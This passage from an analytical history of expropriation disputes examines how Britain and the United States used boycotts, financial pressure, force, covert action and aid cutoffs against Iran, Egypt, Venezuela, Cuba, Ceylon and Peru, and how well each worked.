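Britain added financial pressure. Iran kept much of its foreign currency in London as pounds, which it could change into dollars under an agreement with the Bank of England. In September 1951 the bank cancelled the agreement, so Iran could spend its pounds only in the sterling area, the group of countries that used pounds for trade. Britain also stopped exporting scarce goods to Iran, including sugar, iron and steel.

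From the figures alone, the loss of oil revenue looked disastrous. Robert Carr, the economic counselor at the American embassy in Tehran, estimated that without nationalization AIOC's operations would have brought the Iranian government about £50 million (4.5 billion rials) in the year from March 1951, in a budget of 9.55 billion rials. Brew, who reproduces these figures, adds that oil supplied about 60% of the country's foreign exchange.

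The rest of the economy was less exposed. Agriculture accounted for about 80% of output, and the oil industry operated in one corner of the country and bought little from the rest of it. Most oil export revenue had never reached Iran. Clawson and Sassanpour calculate that from 1948 to 1951 AIOC sent about 72% of its export receipts abroad as profits or spent them on foreign services. The government got 7% to 10%, and the remainder went on production costs, including wages and imported supplies. When exports stopped, Iran lost the government's share and the local wages and purchases. Most of the other losses fell on AIOC and the British treasury.

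Iran also started with foreign reserves that covered more months of imports than Britain's, which covered six, or France's and Germany's, which covered two each. The rial fell on the open market, which made imports more expensive and Iranian goods cheaper for foreigners, so imports dropped and non-oil exports grew. After July 1952 the government paid its bills partly by printing money, issuing 2 billion rials in about six months and increasing the currency in circulation by 20%. Prices did not rise sharply, partly because the harvests of 1951 and 1952 were good. Clawson and Sassanpour report that the urban cost of living rose by less than 5% in total between 1949/50 and 1953/54, although an early fall in prices lowers that total.

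Historians disagree about how close the embargo brought Iran to ruin. Kanwar writes that it bankrupted the Iranian state. Clawson and Sassanpour call Iran an extreme example of a country's ability to adjust to the loss of its foreign earnings. Mary Ann Heiss, whose work Brew discusses, argues that American officials overestimated the damage because they thought of Iran as an industrial country. Brew thinks an Iranian economy without oil might have succeeded if Mosaddeq had kept the country politically stable.

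The economic evidence supports the doubters, at least for the two years the boycott lasted. Iran had to abandon most of its development plan, and the treasury was in serious trouble, but people could still eat and trade. It is less clear how long that could have continued. Reserves run down, printing money becomes more inflationary the longer it continues, and a bad harvest in 1953 or 1954 would have forced Iran to import food with foreign currency it didn't have. In late 1952, Carr thought Mosaddeq could probably avoid runaway inflation unless the crops or the export markets failed.

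British officials had hoped that economic pressure alone would bring Mosaddeq down, but it did not. When he left office in July 1952, huge crowds forced the shah to take him back within days. The boycott had a greater effect on American officials, who became convinced that an Iran without oil would eventually collapse and fall to the communists. Brew considers this belief the main reason the United States decided to remove Mosaddeq, and points out that Iran showed few outward signs of collapse in late 1952.

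### The fight over the canal tolls

The Suez Canal's output was passage, and its former owners tried to stop Egypt from collecting payment for it. Shipowners had always paid most of their tolls in London and Paris. After the seizure, Britain and France told their shipowners to keep paying the old company, so Egypt was still not receiving most of the tolls in mid-September 1956.

Britain also froze Egypt's sterling on 28 July, two days after the seizure. Egypt had more than £100 million in London, mostly earned by supplying British forces during the Second World War. The freeze did less harm than one of that size might have, because under a 1951 agreement Britain was already due to release most of the money only gradually, over ten years or more. France and the United States also froze Egyptian funds. The American order covered the canal company's dollars as well as the Egyptian government's,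 to prevent Egypt from claiming the company's money abroad.

In September the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed a Suez Canal Users' Association. This association of shipping nations would hire its own pilots, organize its own convoys and collect the tolls, then pay Egypt for the use of its facilities. Dulles based the plan on the Constantinople Convention of 1888, which guaranteed ships of all nations free passage, and reasoned that the users could exercise that right together.

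The plan still depended on Egypt, because a ship carrying one of the association's pilots needed Egyptian signal stations, dredgers, tugs and permission to enter. Egypt refused to cooperate. Eden told Parliament on 12 September that if Egypt interfered with the association, Britain and the others would be free to take further steps. The next day Dulles said that the United States did not intend to shoot its way through the canal, and that American ships would go around Africa if Egypt turned them away. By the time the association formally opened in London on 1 October, with 15 members, Egypt's own pilots had been running full convoys for two weeks.

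The association could still have collected the tolls, but its members did not have to pay it. American-flagged ships were already paying Egypt, under protest. Many other American-owned ships flew Liberian or Panamanian flags, and Dulles was reluctant to give them orders. On 2 October he told reporters that he knew of no teeth in the plan.

### Why the ships kept coming

Shipowners could have avoided the canal by sailing around Africa, but that lengthened the voyage from Kuwait to London from about 6,500 miles to 11,300, adding two weeks at 14 knots. Based on Nasser's figure for the canal's 1955 revenue, the average toll was about £2,400 a ship. If a ship cost only £500 a day to run, the detour would have cost £7,000, nearly three times the toll.

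Oil made up more than half of the canal's cargo, and a boycott would again have run into a shortage of tankers. A tanker that went around Africa both ways delivered a little over half as much oil in a year, so Europe would have needed about 70% more tankers to bring in the same amount. The big oil companies had profited from extra sales when they boycotted Iran, but a boycott of the canal would have left them short of ships and their customers short of oil. Both shortages occurred that winter, when sunken ships closed the canal and Britain rationed gasoline.

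A boycott of the canal would also have been hard to organize. Britain had the largest share of the traffic, but less than a third. A Norwegian or Greek shipowner who avoided the canal would have lost business to a rival and made almost no difference to Egypt's income.

When the canal reopened in April 1957, Egypt asked for tolls to be paid in full, in advance, to its own canal authority. It also published a declaration accepting the 1888 convention and promising not to raise tolls by more than 1% a year without negotiation. That removed the most respectable reason for refusing to pay. Britain advised its shipowners to wait, and for a month their foreign competitors used the canal without them. On 13 May Harold Macmillan, who had succeeded Eden as prime minister, told Parliament that British shipowners could use the canal again. Eight Conservative members left the parliamentary party in protest.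 French ships stayed away until June.

### When a boycott works

A boycott works when the boycotters can replace the product and a few firms control its sale. If they can't replace it, they run short before the host runs out of money. If there are many sellers or users, each can gain by breaking the boycott, and nobody can watch them all. Iran's crude oil met both conditions in 1951, but the Suez Canal met neither.

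The conditions for a boycott can also change while the type of asset stays the same. After Libya nationalized BP's oil fields in 1971, the company pursued the oil in foreign courts, as it had done against Iran. In *BP (Libya) Ltd v Astro Protector Compania Naviera SA, Sincat and Linoco* (1973), it asked an Italian court in Syracuse to decide who owned a cargo. By then oil was getting scarce. Independent refiners, European state companies and the Soviet bloc all wanted supplies that didn't depend on the seven big companies, and Libya found buyers. The US Supreme Court had observed in 1964 that rulings against an expropriating country might deter it very little if others would buy its goods at roughly the same price.

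## Armed force and covert action by the owner's government

A boycott takes months or years to hurt a host state, and British ministers considered military force as a quicker option from the start. In the spring of 1951 their military chiefs began planning Operation Buccaneer, in which troops would land on Abadan island and hold the refinery. The government ordered a parachute brigade to Cyprus and kept warships near the island, but the landing never took place.

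### Why Britain did not occupy Abadan

The defense minister, Emanuel Shinwell, warned in May that if Iran got away with the seizure, Egypt might try to nationalize the Suez Canal next. Morrison, the foreign secretary, also leaned toward force, but Clement Attlee, the prime minister, did not. He told the cabinet on 12 July that an occupation might fail to bring down Mosaddeq and could unite Iranians against Britain, and that nobody could work the wells or the refinery without Iranians. His government had also just nationalized Britain's own coal mines and railways, which made it awkward to fight over the principle of nationalization.

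Attlee's point about the workers was strong, since nearly all of them were Iranian and the refinery would have been useless to Britain without them. British troops could probably have captured the island quickly, but to keep the refinery supplied with crude oil they would also have had to hold the pipelines and the inland oil fields, which would have required a much larger force.

Britain was also short of troops. When workers at Abadan went on strike in 1946, Britain had moved a brigade from India to Basra, just across the border in Iraq, but India became independent the following year. In his secret inquiry, Rohan Butler counted the loss of India among the causes of the defeat, according to *What the Butler saw*. He also blamed a weak Labour government, complacency in the company and the civil service, and interference from the United States.

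The Americans had said early on that they would support force only if Iran's government asked for it, Soviet troops entered the country, communists seized power in Tehran, or British lives were in danger. A 1921 treaty allowed Soviet troops into Iran under some conditions, and American officials feared that a British landing in the south would give Moscow an excuse to occupy the north. On 27 September, the day Iran gave the remaining British staff notice to leave, the British cabinet discussed force again. President Truman had just refused to back it, and ministers agreed that Britain could not risk a break with the United States over Abadan.

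### The coup of August 1953

Winston Churchill had accused Attlee's government of running away, but he did not invade either after becoming prime minister in October 1951. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, already had a network of politicians, editors and street organizers in Tehran. It lost its base there when Britain and Iran broke off relations in October 1952, and from then on it needed American help. Christopher Woodhouse, an MI6 officer, took a plan to Washington the next month. He wrote in his memoirs that he stressed the danger of communism rather than Britain's oil, so that the Americans would not think Britain was using them.

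Truman's officials hesitated. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, was more willing, and in July he and Churchill approved a joint operation. To make it look legal, the shah would sign one decree dismissing Mosaddeq and another appointing a retired general, Fazlollah Zahedi. Meanwhile, agents would try to influence the press, the clergy and the army.

The first attempt failed. On the night of 15 August Mosaddeq's guards arrested the colonel who delivered the dismissal, and the shah fled to Baghdad and then to Rome. CIA headquarters thought the operation was over. But Zahedi's supporters spread copies of the decrees around Tehran, and on 19 August crowds marched through the city. Army units with tanks joined them and attacked Mosaddeq's house. About 200 to 300 people died. Mosaddeq gave himself up the next day and spent the rest of his life in prison or under house arrest.

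Historians disagree about why the United States took part in the 1953 coup. In *The Coup* (2013), Ervand Abrahamian argues that Washington was as determined as London to stop Iran from controlling its own oil, because other producers would have followed, and that talk of communism was mostly a cover. American proposals for a settlement are consistent with his view, since they always left real control of the oil with foreign companies. But American oil companies had plenty of oil elsewhere at the time, and their government had to persuade them to join the consortium that later ran Iran's industry. Their reluctance is evidence against simple greed as the motive, though it does not rule out a fear that other producers would copy Iran.

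The argument that fear of communism was the motive also has a weakness. American intelligence analysts predicted in November 1952 that the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, would not gain control in 1953. Officials may have been worried about a later collapse, which they expected if the boycott went on. Painter and Brew combine the two motives. In their account, the Americans and the British feared losing Iran, and possibly the whole Middle East and its oil, to communist control. This reading seems the most convincing, because oil was a large part of why a communist Iran was so alarming.

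Other historians give Iranians the main role in the coup. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that the CIA's plan had already failed by 16 August and that senior clerics and royalist officers caused the events of the 19th. Mosaddeq had made himself easier to overthrow. Several of his best-known allies had deserted him, and that month he had closed parliament after a referendum with separate polling places for yes and no votes. But foreign agents had obtained the decrees, hidden Zahedi and recruited some of the officers. The coup probably needed both the agents' preparations and Iranians who wanted Mosaddeq gone.

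The 1953 coup removed Mosaddeq's government. Britain and Iran restored diplomatic relations that December, and AIOC returned in 1954 as one member of a consortium. According to Painter and Brew, the outcome also strengthened the shah and kept Western companies in control of poorer countries' resources for another twenty years.

Iran kept formal title to the oil. Zahedi depended on Western money, but nationalization was so popular that he never tried to repeal the law, and the negotiators designed the settlement to fit it. AIOC therefore got back less than half of what it had held, and lost even that when the 1979 revolution brought in a government hostile to Britain and the United States.

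### The plan to take the canal

In 1956, some British ministers remembered the removal of Mosaddeq and assumed that the Americans would want a more cooperative leader in Egypt too, according to *What's the Context?*. But the Americans preferred to keep Nasser in power as a barrier against the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also said he would not let Britain use the United States as a "cat's paw" to protect its oil interests. *Origins* adds that he expected an attack to spread anti-Western feeling across the region and help the Soviets.

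Britain and France began to prepare an invasion within days of the seizure, but they had no good pretext for one as long as Egypt kept the ships moving. At a secret meeting in Sèvres, outside Paris, between 22 and 24 October, they agreed with Israel that it would provide one by attacking across the Sinai toward the canal. Britain and France would then order both armies to withdraw from the canal, as if they were only separating the combatants. They expected Nasser to refuse to give up Egyptian territory, and they planned then to occupy the canal zone and remove him.

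Israel attacked on 29 October, and Britain and France issued their ultimatum the next day. This surprised American officials, who were preoccupied with the uprising in Hungary, a war scare between Israel and Jordan, and their own presidential election, and had believed assurances from London and Paris that no attack was imminent.

The pretext also slowed the invasion. The main fleet needed about six days to sail from Malta, and because its stated purpose was to stop the fighting, it could hardly arrive before the fighting began. British planes began bombing Egyptian airfields on 31 October, but the first paratroopers did not land at Port Said until 5 November, and the seaborne troops landed the next day.

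Egypt used the interval to close the canal. It began sinking ships in the channel on 1 November, and by the time the fighting ended, roughly fifty wrecks and other obstructions blocked the way. When the ceasefire took effect, British and French troops had advanced about 23 miles down the canal, less than a quarter of its length. Even if they had taken all of it, no ship could have passed through. The canal stayed closed to normal traffic for about five months, which meant more than 6,000 lost transits at the 43 ships a day that Egypt's pilots had been handling.

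The attack also cut off other oil. Saboteurs in Syria blew up pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq to the Mediterranean, and Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France. Within a week Britain had lost most of its oil from the Middle East, a supply Eden had gone to war partly to protect.

### The run on the pound

Britain could get replacement oil from the Americas, but it had to pay in dollars. It also needed dollars to keep its promise to hold the pound at about $2.80, because the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars whenever others sold them. Traders who doubted the promise sold pounds before their value could fall, which drained Britain's dollar reserves and gave others a reason to sell.

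Britain lost $57 million of its reserves in September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. That left $1,965 million, just under the $2 billion that the Treasury regarded as the safe minimum. At November's rate the reserves would have lasted seven more months, but people holding pounds would have sold them before the reserves ran out.

Countries in this kind of trouble normally borrow foreign currency from the International Monetary Fund. The United States had the most votes there and made clear it would not support a loan until Britain stopped fighting. Harold Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, told his colleagues on 6 November that Britain had lost £100 million, or $280 million, in the past week. The true figure was closer to $85 million. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

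Eden faced other pressures besides money. The United Nations had called for a ceasefire, the Soviet Union was threatening London and Paris with nuclear weapons, and Israel and Egypt had almost stopped fighting, which removed the pretext for landing. But finance better explains why Britain gave way faster than France. France had arranged its own credit with the International Monetary Fund in October, before the attack, and its ministers wanted to carry on but could not do so alone.

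Eisenhower still wanted the troops out after the ceasefire, and until Britain agreed he held back the International Monetary Fund's money and an emergency plan to ship American oil to Europe. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion for Britain, its largest package up to then, and the last British and French soldiers left before Christmas. Nasser was still in office and more popular than ever, and he now had a reason to refuse any foreign role in running the canal.

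### Venezuela: the contracts of 2007

The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026 is the most recent case of a home state using force and citing old seizures to justify it. Venezuela first nationalized its oil in 1976. It paid about twenty foreign companies roughly $1 billion, with little dispute, according to FactCheck.org's *Explaining Trump’s Claim That Venezuela ‘Stole’ U.S. Oil*. In the 1990s it invited foreign companies back to develop the Orinoco Belt, a huge area of very heavy crude.

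By 2007 those companies had built their plants, and President Hugo Chávez changed the terms to give the state oil company, PDVSA, at least 60% of each Orinoco project. Chevron and at least three others accepted smaller stakes and stayed. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and the government took their projects. Exxon lost a 41.67% stake in the Cerro Negro heavy-oil project and a 50% stake in the La Ceiba project.

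At the time, a State Department spokesman accepted that Venezuela had the right to change its ownership rules and asked only for fair compensation. The companies turned to arbitration. ConocoPhillips (2026) says in a letter to members of Congress that a tribunal ruled the seizure unlawful in 2013 and in 2019 ordered Venezuela to pay $8.5 billion plus interest. Venezuela has paid only a fraction of what it owes the two companies. Chevron did better by staying. It was producing about a quarter of Venezuela's oil by early 2026, as Simon (2026) reports in *Trump wants U.S. oil companies in Venezuela. Here’s what to know*.

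### The raid of January 2026

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced a blockade of Venezuelan oil tankers and wrote that it would last until Venezuela returned all the "Oil, Land, and other Assets" it had stolen (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Early on 3 January 2026, in a raid lasting about two and a half hours, American forces attacked targets around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro, whom they flew to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Trump told reporters that day that American skill had built the Venezuelan oil industry and that "the socialist regime stole it from us". *Donald Trump claimed Venezuela stole US oil assets* (Harvey and Darragh, 2026) treats the accusation as part of his justification for the operation, alongside the criminal charges.

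The accusation confused what was taken and who owned it. The oil in the ground had always belonged to Venezuela. Chávez took shares in projects, which belonged to companies, not to the United States. The Inquirer goes further and says that officials did not throw the companies out, which is true in the sense that the companies could have stayed on worse terms. But ConocoPhillips lost its investments without payment, and an international tribunal found this unlawful. The company says it knew nothing of the raid in advance.

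Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept most of the state in place. She has since worked closely with Washington. Venezuela changed its oil law the same month she took office, although American sanctions did not disappear, as Lopez (2026) notes in *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes*.

### Who owns the oil now

The intervention in Venezuela has not returned the old projects to their former owners. Progressive International's *ExxonMobil Returns to Venezuela as Israeli Firm Eyes Stake* (2026) reports that the state must still hold the majority in any joint venture, although new contracts let a foreign company with a minority share run the fields and sell the oil. Progressive International is a left-wing network that opposes the intervention, but this part of its account mostly describes the law.

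Exxon's chief executive called Venezuela "uninvestable" in January. On 9 November the company signed a memorandum with PDVSA to study possible projects. The memorandum commits Exxon to nothing, according to Offshore Engineer's *ExxonMobil Takes First Step Toward Venezuela Oil Return* (2026). Progressive International cites a report that Exxon is negotiating for a Russian state company's 40% stake in Petromonagas, formerly Cerro Negro. If the report is correct, Exxon may have to pay to return to a project it once partly owned.

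The largest new deal covers fields that Exxon and ConocoPhillips never worked. In August Trump announced that a new company, formed by the US government and a private operator, would get the rights to 17 untapped fields for 100 years. Associated Press' *What we know about Trump’s deal* (2026) reports that the fields could hold 65 billion barrels, and that nobody has published the agreement. Mishra's *US secures access for majority control of 65bbbl of Venezuelan oil* (2026) reports that the American government will have majority control. The US government, which had complained of nationalization, has thus acquired its own stake in the oil.

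Some Venezuelan owners have lost out in the reshuffle. A California company won contracts for six oil fields that the heirs of Venezuelan businessman Oswaldo Cisneros had controlled weeks earlier (Martín and Singer, 2026, *How Venezuela pushed aside a local oil company*).

### What happened to the companies' claims

After the raid, the United States took control of the money from Venezuela's oil exports, but Trump blocked American creditors from collecting from it. His executive order, the White House's *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026), issued six days after the raid, declares that the money belongs to Venezuela and bars courts from seizing it for creditors. A Treasury license, OFAC's *General License No. 52C*, lets American companies do business with PDVSA but does not authorize them to settle or enforce arbitration awards.

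When ConocoPhillips's chief executive, Ryan Lance, raised the company's losses at the White House, Trump replied that the government would not look at what people had lost in the past, "because that was their fault", Argus Media reports. The energy secretary called repayment a longer-term issue and wanted to use the money to stabilize Venezuela's economy first. That priority makes some sense, because a government that lost its oil income to creditors might have fallen before it could carry out any reforms.

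The State Department says it has returned $12.11 billion of Venezuelan oil money, or 98.7% of the total, according to The Rio Times' *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash* (2026). The whole fund was therefore about $12.3 billion, too little to both return that amount and pay the $12 billion that ConocoPhillips alone claims. Progressive International quotes an adviser to the Venezuelan government who said that Washington had kept about $4.7 billion to pay for the raid, which does not fit the State Department's figures.

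ConocoPhillips still puts collecting its awards ahead of any new drilling (Wethe 2026, *ConocoPhillips seeks Venezuela compensation before resuming drilling*). Its best prospect of payment is Citgo, a US oil refiner owned by PDVSA. A Delaware court ordered the sale of Citgo's parent company for $5.9 billion to pay creditors who are owed more than $20 billion, so on average they would get less than 30 cents on the dollar. By December 2026 one of them, the mining company Gold Reserve, was asking the court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing Citgo's recovery and a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). The creditors had won this route to payment in court years before the raid.

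### What has to be in place for force to work

The United States decided the outcome each time Britain considered force or covert action. It opposed British plans in 1951 and 1956 but agreed in 1953, when it believed that removing Iran's leader would keep communists out of power. A home state that relies on an ally for money, oil or protection needs that ally's consent to act. In 2026 the United States did not rely on any ally in this way, and no other government could stop it.

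The owner's government also needs the asset to survive the operation. Landing troops at a canal or a refinery brings the fighting to the asset, and the host can block a canal with old ships in a few days or set fire to a refinery. A coup or a raid in the capital avoids this. Abadan was hundreds of miles from the fighting in Tehran, and Venezuela's main oil fields are far from Caracas. Venezuela produced about 1.16 million barrels a day in October 2026, compared with about 860,000 in the November before the raid.

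Finally, someone in the host state has to be willing to undo the seizure and able to stay in power afterwards. In Guatemala in 1954, a rebel force organized by the CIA helped drive out President Jacobo Árbenz, and his successor returned the land Árbenz had taken from the American-owned United Fruit Company. No such government came to power in Cuba. Fidel Castro's army defeated a CIA-trained force of about 1,400 exiles at the Bay of Pigs within three days in 1961, and Cuba kept the American companies it had seized.

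A friendly new government may also want to keep the asset. Augusto Pinochet, the general who overthrew Allende in Chile in 1973, welcomed foreign investors and agreed to compensate the American copper companies, but he kept their biggest mines under state ownership. Copper was Chile's main export, and by law part of the money from it went to the armed forces.

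## Aid cutoffs and trade penalties

A home state that doesn't want to use force can withdraw benefits it was giving the host voluntarily, such as development loans or access to a protected market. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American aid as a means of pressure, points out that cutting aid hurts the recipient far more than the donor. This makes the threat more credible than a threat to end ordinary trade, which would hurt both sides.

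### Cuba's sugar quota

In 1960 American law set a quota for how much sugar each foreign country could sell in the United States. The quotas were valuable because the American price was usually well above the world price, and Cuba had by far the largest. That summer Cuba seized three foreign-owned oil refineries that had refused to process Soviet crude. A law of 6 July let President Eisenhower give Cuba's quota to other countries, and he immediately cut 700,000 tons from what Cuba could still sell that year.

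The cut did the United States little harm, and other sugar growers gained from it. Peru got a quota of 273,827 tons for the year after the July law, though the US State Department had turned down its request for 250,000 tons in April. But the Soviet Union offered to buy the sugar that Cuba could no longer sell to Americans, and by the end of October Fidel Castro's government had taken nearly all the American businesses in Cuba, for which it has never paid. The cut may have sped up the seizures, but it did not start them, since Castro had already begun taking American-owned land.

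### A telephone company in Brazil

American business groups wanted a general rule, and in July 1959 one of them asked the State Department to announce that no government agency would lend or give money to a country that took American property without prompt payment. The department did nothing, according to *The American Congress and Foreign Policy Making* (McInnis 1973), a thesis on how the rule eventually became law.

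On 16 February 1962 Leonel Brizola, governor of the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, took over the local subsidiary of the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT). The company valued its telephone system at $6 million to $8 million, and Brizola deposited about $400,000. The state had allowed no significant rise in telephone rates since 1954, despite high inflation, so the service had deteriorated and the company had become unpopular. In 1959 ITT offered to invest $40 million in return for higher rates, but the offer failed. A Washington lawyer told McInnis that the system was losing money and that ITT would have been glad to part with it. ITT had asked the American embassy to arrange a loan from food-aid funds so that Brizola could pay.

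ITT's loss was small compared with the aid Brazil was receiving. In April 1962 the United States promised $131 million for the country's poor northeast alone. But many members of Congress saw the seizure as the start of another Cuba, and on 1 March 1962 Senator Russell Long had proposed ending aid to any country that allowed such takings. President Kennedy objected that this would put the interests of individual businesses ahead of American interests in whole countries. Congress added a version of the rule to the foreign aid bill anyway, and Kennedy signed the bill on 1 August. The rule is usually called the Hickenlooper Amendment, after Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, one of its two main sponsors.

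### What the Hickenlooper Amendment requires

The amendment is still law, in a softened form, as part of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions against furnishing assistance*. It protects property owned by American citizens or by companies that are at least half American-owned, and it applies to three kinds of action since the start of 1962:

- nationalizing, expropriating or seizing ownership or control of the property
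- taking steps to repudiate or nullify a contract
- imposing discriminatory taxes or restrictive operating conditions that have the effect of a seizure

The last of these covers creeping expropriation. In 1963 Congress added the clause on contracts to help oil companies whose contracts Argentina had cancelled. Actions by a state or province count too, so a country can lose its aid because of what a governor like Brizola does.

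The host has a reasonable time, at most six months, to take "appropriate steps", which may include arbitration, to meet its obligations under international law. Those obligations include speedy compensation for the full value of the property in convertible currency, which is close to the Hull formula. The host does not have to finish paying within six months, but if it has not taken appropriate steps in the time allowed, the president "shall suspend assistance" until satisfied that it is taking them. A separate clause stops governments from using American development aid to pay the owners.

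The 1962 text did not let the president waive the penalty, but since 1973 presidents have been able to do so by certifying to Congress that a waiver is important to the national interest. Even before 1973, the phrase "appropriate steps" left plenty of room for delay. Hickenlooper called the phrase "weasel words" in October 1962, two months after the amendment became law.

### Ceylon: aid suspended

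Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was the first country to lose aid under the amendment. In 1962 Sirimavo Bandaranaike's government took over about a quarter of the island's filling stations, along with oil storage and ship-fueling facilities. It gave them to a new state corporation that would sell Soviet oil in competition with the former owners, Shell and the American companies Esso and Caltex. The corporation chose which stations it wanted and set the price of fuel for everyone.

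After six months without a settlement, the United States suspended aid from 1 February 1963. *Government Statements on United States Suspension of Assistance to Ceylon* (1963) dates the public announcement to 8 February. *Ceylon And U.S. Aid* (1963), an article in The Press, put the lost aid at just over a million dollars for the year. The United States continued to send milk and flour for the school lunches of more than 1.8 million children. According to the newspaper, Ceylon had probably not paid because it was short of foreign currency and the bill was large. If so, the suspension gave Ceylon little reason to pay and slightly reduced the money it had available.

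That July, Kennedy's adviser Robert Komer told him that relations had gone "from bad to worse" since the suspension. Komer thought the left had used the suspension to push Bandaranaike further, and that Ceylon was now likely to squeeze the oil companies out entirely. Lanka Reporter's *Secret White House Memo* quotes his note.

An election changed the outcome. Bandaranaike's government fell in December 1964 over a plan to take control of the country's largest newspaper group, and voters replaced it the following March. The new prime minister, Dudley Senanayake, wanted to compensate the companies, and Time's *Ceylon* predicted that a settlement would bring American aid back. Ceylon signed compensation agreements on 22 June 1965, more than two years after the cutoff. A month later, the United States and Britain asked the World Bank to coordinate emergency aid for the island, according to the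 World Bank's *Conclusions of Meeting on Ceylon Economic Report* (1965). The United States then resumed its own aid.

Shell's treatment is the best evidence on whether the suspension helped. When an MP complained about the American cutoff, the British government replied that it had nothing to do with Shell's negotiations (Hansard, 1963). Yet Shell signed on the same day as Esso and Caltex, whose agreements appear in the text of Ceylon's compensation law published by LawNet. Ceylon also accepted the principle of fair market value for Shell's claim (Hansard, 1966). Shell may have benefited from American pressure without Britain having to apply any. But nothing suggests that the American companies got their agreements sooner because of the suspension.

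### Peru: aid withheld without saying so

The dispute in Peru was much larger. The International Petroleum Company (IPC), a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, held oil fields in the north under a title that Peruvians had contested since the nineteenth century. Ernest Siracusa, then second-in-command at the American embassy, described what followed in an oral history excerpted in Foster (2020), *An Expropriation Saga in Peru*. President Fernando Belaúnde promised in July 1963 to settle the matter within 90 days but took five years, repeatedly agreeing terms with the company and then producing different ones. When he signed an agreement in August 1968, a minister announced that one of its pages was missing. The scandal gave the army its opportunity, and General Juan Velasco seized power on 3 October.

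Velasco took the oil fields and the refinery at Talara six days later. But IPC still owned the distribution network, and it refused to buy crude oil it considered its own. Filling stations began to run dry. On 28 January 1969 the government took over the rest of the company. It also demanded payment for the oil IPC had extracted over the years, a claim that reached about $840 million by Siracusa's account. The company valued its property in Peru at roughly $120 million, so the government could acknowledge a duty to pay for the property and still insist that IPC owed it money.

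McInnis cites an estimate that full sanctions would have cost Peru about $60 million a year. At that rate, two years of sanctions would have cost as much as the property was worth. Roughly half of the annual loss would have come from sugar, because the Sugar Act also required Washington to suspend Peru's quota. Figures in the CIA's *Peru's Short-Run Economic Prospects* (1969) imply that the quota was worth about $30 million a year. Peru normally exported 450,000 tons of sugar a year, and it could earn about $137 a ton in the United States, compared with $70 on the world market.

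The six months ran out in April 1969, soon after Richard Nixon became president. Siracusa recalled that the embassy found a way to gain time, because IPC could still appeal to the Peruvian administration. Over Easter weekend he and a special envoy put the idea to Nixon, who approved it. The Nixon administration argued that the appeal and its own talks with Peru counted as "appropriate steps". According to Siracusa, Nixon added that Washington could keep up the pressure by withholding its own help and blocking help from others, as long as it didn't announce this.

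This became the policy. According to the US State Department, Washington withheld new development loans, just as formal sanctions would have required. In January 1970 Secretary of State William Rogers recommended continuing the "non-overt economic pressures" while deferring the amendment. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, he also decided against government financing for American copper mines in Peru for the time being. Kissinger (1969) told Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that IPC officials wanted a long delay and thought six months was too short for such a complicated dispute.

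Congress had written the law to prevent this, but *The United States Congress and the Peruvian Revolution, 1968-1975* finds that members cared more about American fishing boats that Peru had seized in waters it claimed up to 200 miles from its coast.

The CIA thought that formal sanctions would do Peru little extra harm in 1969. Peru had received few new American loans since 1967, and Washington was already delaying payouts from earlier loans. The threat of sanctions had also made foreign banks and suppliers nervous. Short-term credit to Peru fell by $75 million to $100 million in 1968 and by another $30 million to $40 million in early 1969, although much of the 1968 drop came from Peru importing less. Peru's foreign reserves still grew, and Japan offered more than $30 million in credit to refurbish the seized refinery. The CIA expected more damage later, because American companies were planning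 $600 million to $700 million of mining investments that depended heavily on US government finance.

In 1974 Peru made a payment that each side could describe as it liked. Siracusa credited quiet pressure, but he had helped design that policy, and by then a new loan or a bad harvest might have mattered as much. The pressure may have helped IPC's owner get some money, but it did not stop Velasco from taking other American companies in the meantime.

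### Court claims and development banks

In *Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court followed the usual rule and refused to question Cuba's seizure of some sugar. Congress responded that year with another amendment sponsored by Hickenlooper. It requires courts to apply international law when someone claims property that a foreign state has taken since the start of 1959, unless the president asks them not to for foreign policy reasons.

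The aim was to let former owners claim seized goods that entered the United States, often the largest market for such goods. This raises the risk for American buyers, as AIOC's lawsuits did for buyers of Iranian oil. It has no effect on a host state that can sell elsewhere, as Cuba could.

The Gonzalez Amendment of March 1972, which the Nixon administration opposed, requires the American representatives at the Inter-American Development Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the World Bank's fund for poor countries to vote against loans to a country that has taken American property without compensation. There are exceptions, such as when the host is negotiating in good faith, but Congress defined them more tightly than "appropriate steps". The United States could block some of the Inter-American bank's loans by itself. To block other loans, it needed the votes of other members, who had no particular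 reason to punish a country for taking an American company.

### Should the penalty be automatic?

Hickenlooper believed that his amendment deterred seizures only because the president had no choice about applying it. There is some logic to this, because a host state weighing a seizure has to multiply the penalty by the chance that it will be imposed. If Peru stood to lose $60 million a year, P in the earlier inequality would rise by 60 if Peru was certain of the penalty, but by only 6 if it thought the chance was one in ten. A fixed rule could also protect the president from lobbying. When the president can choose, every company will press for action on its own behalf, and a well-connected one may get a penalty that another could not.

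The lawyer Phanor Eder thought Nixon's failure to punish Peru had been disastrous and had encouraged later seizures elsewhere in Latin America. He wrote that a big stick that turned out to be papier-mâché was worse than none. Bolivia took Gulf Oil's property in October 1969, six months after Nixon's decision. But as Lillich points out in *Requiem for Hickenlooper* (1975), Eder conceded that he had evidence of a connection, but not proof.

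Lillich, an international lawyer, took the opposite view. He counted only one formal use of the amendment, in Ceylon, and thought it had been counterproductive. In January 1969 the State Department also warned that sanctions against Peru would unite Latin American opinion against the United States, and it regretted that the law left no time to negotiate. Before the seizure, a public deadline had also made compromise harder. Belaúnde would have seemed to be giving in to threats, and IPC, which seems to have expected Washington's full support, had less reason to make concessions.

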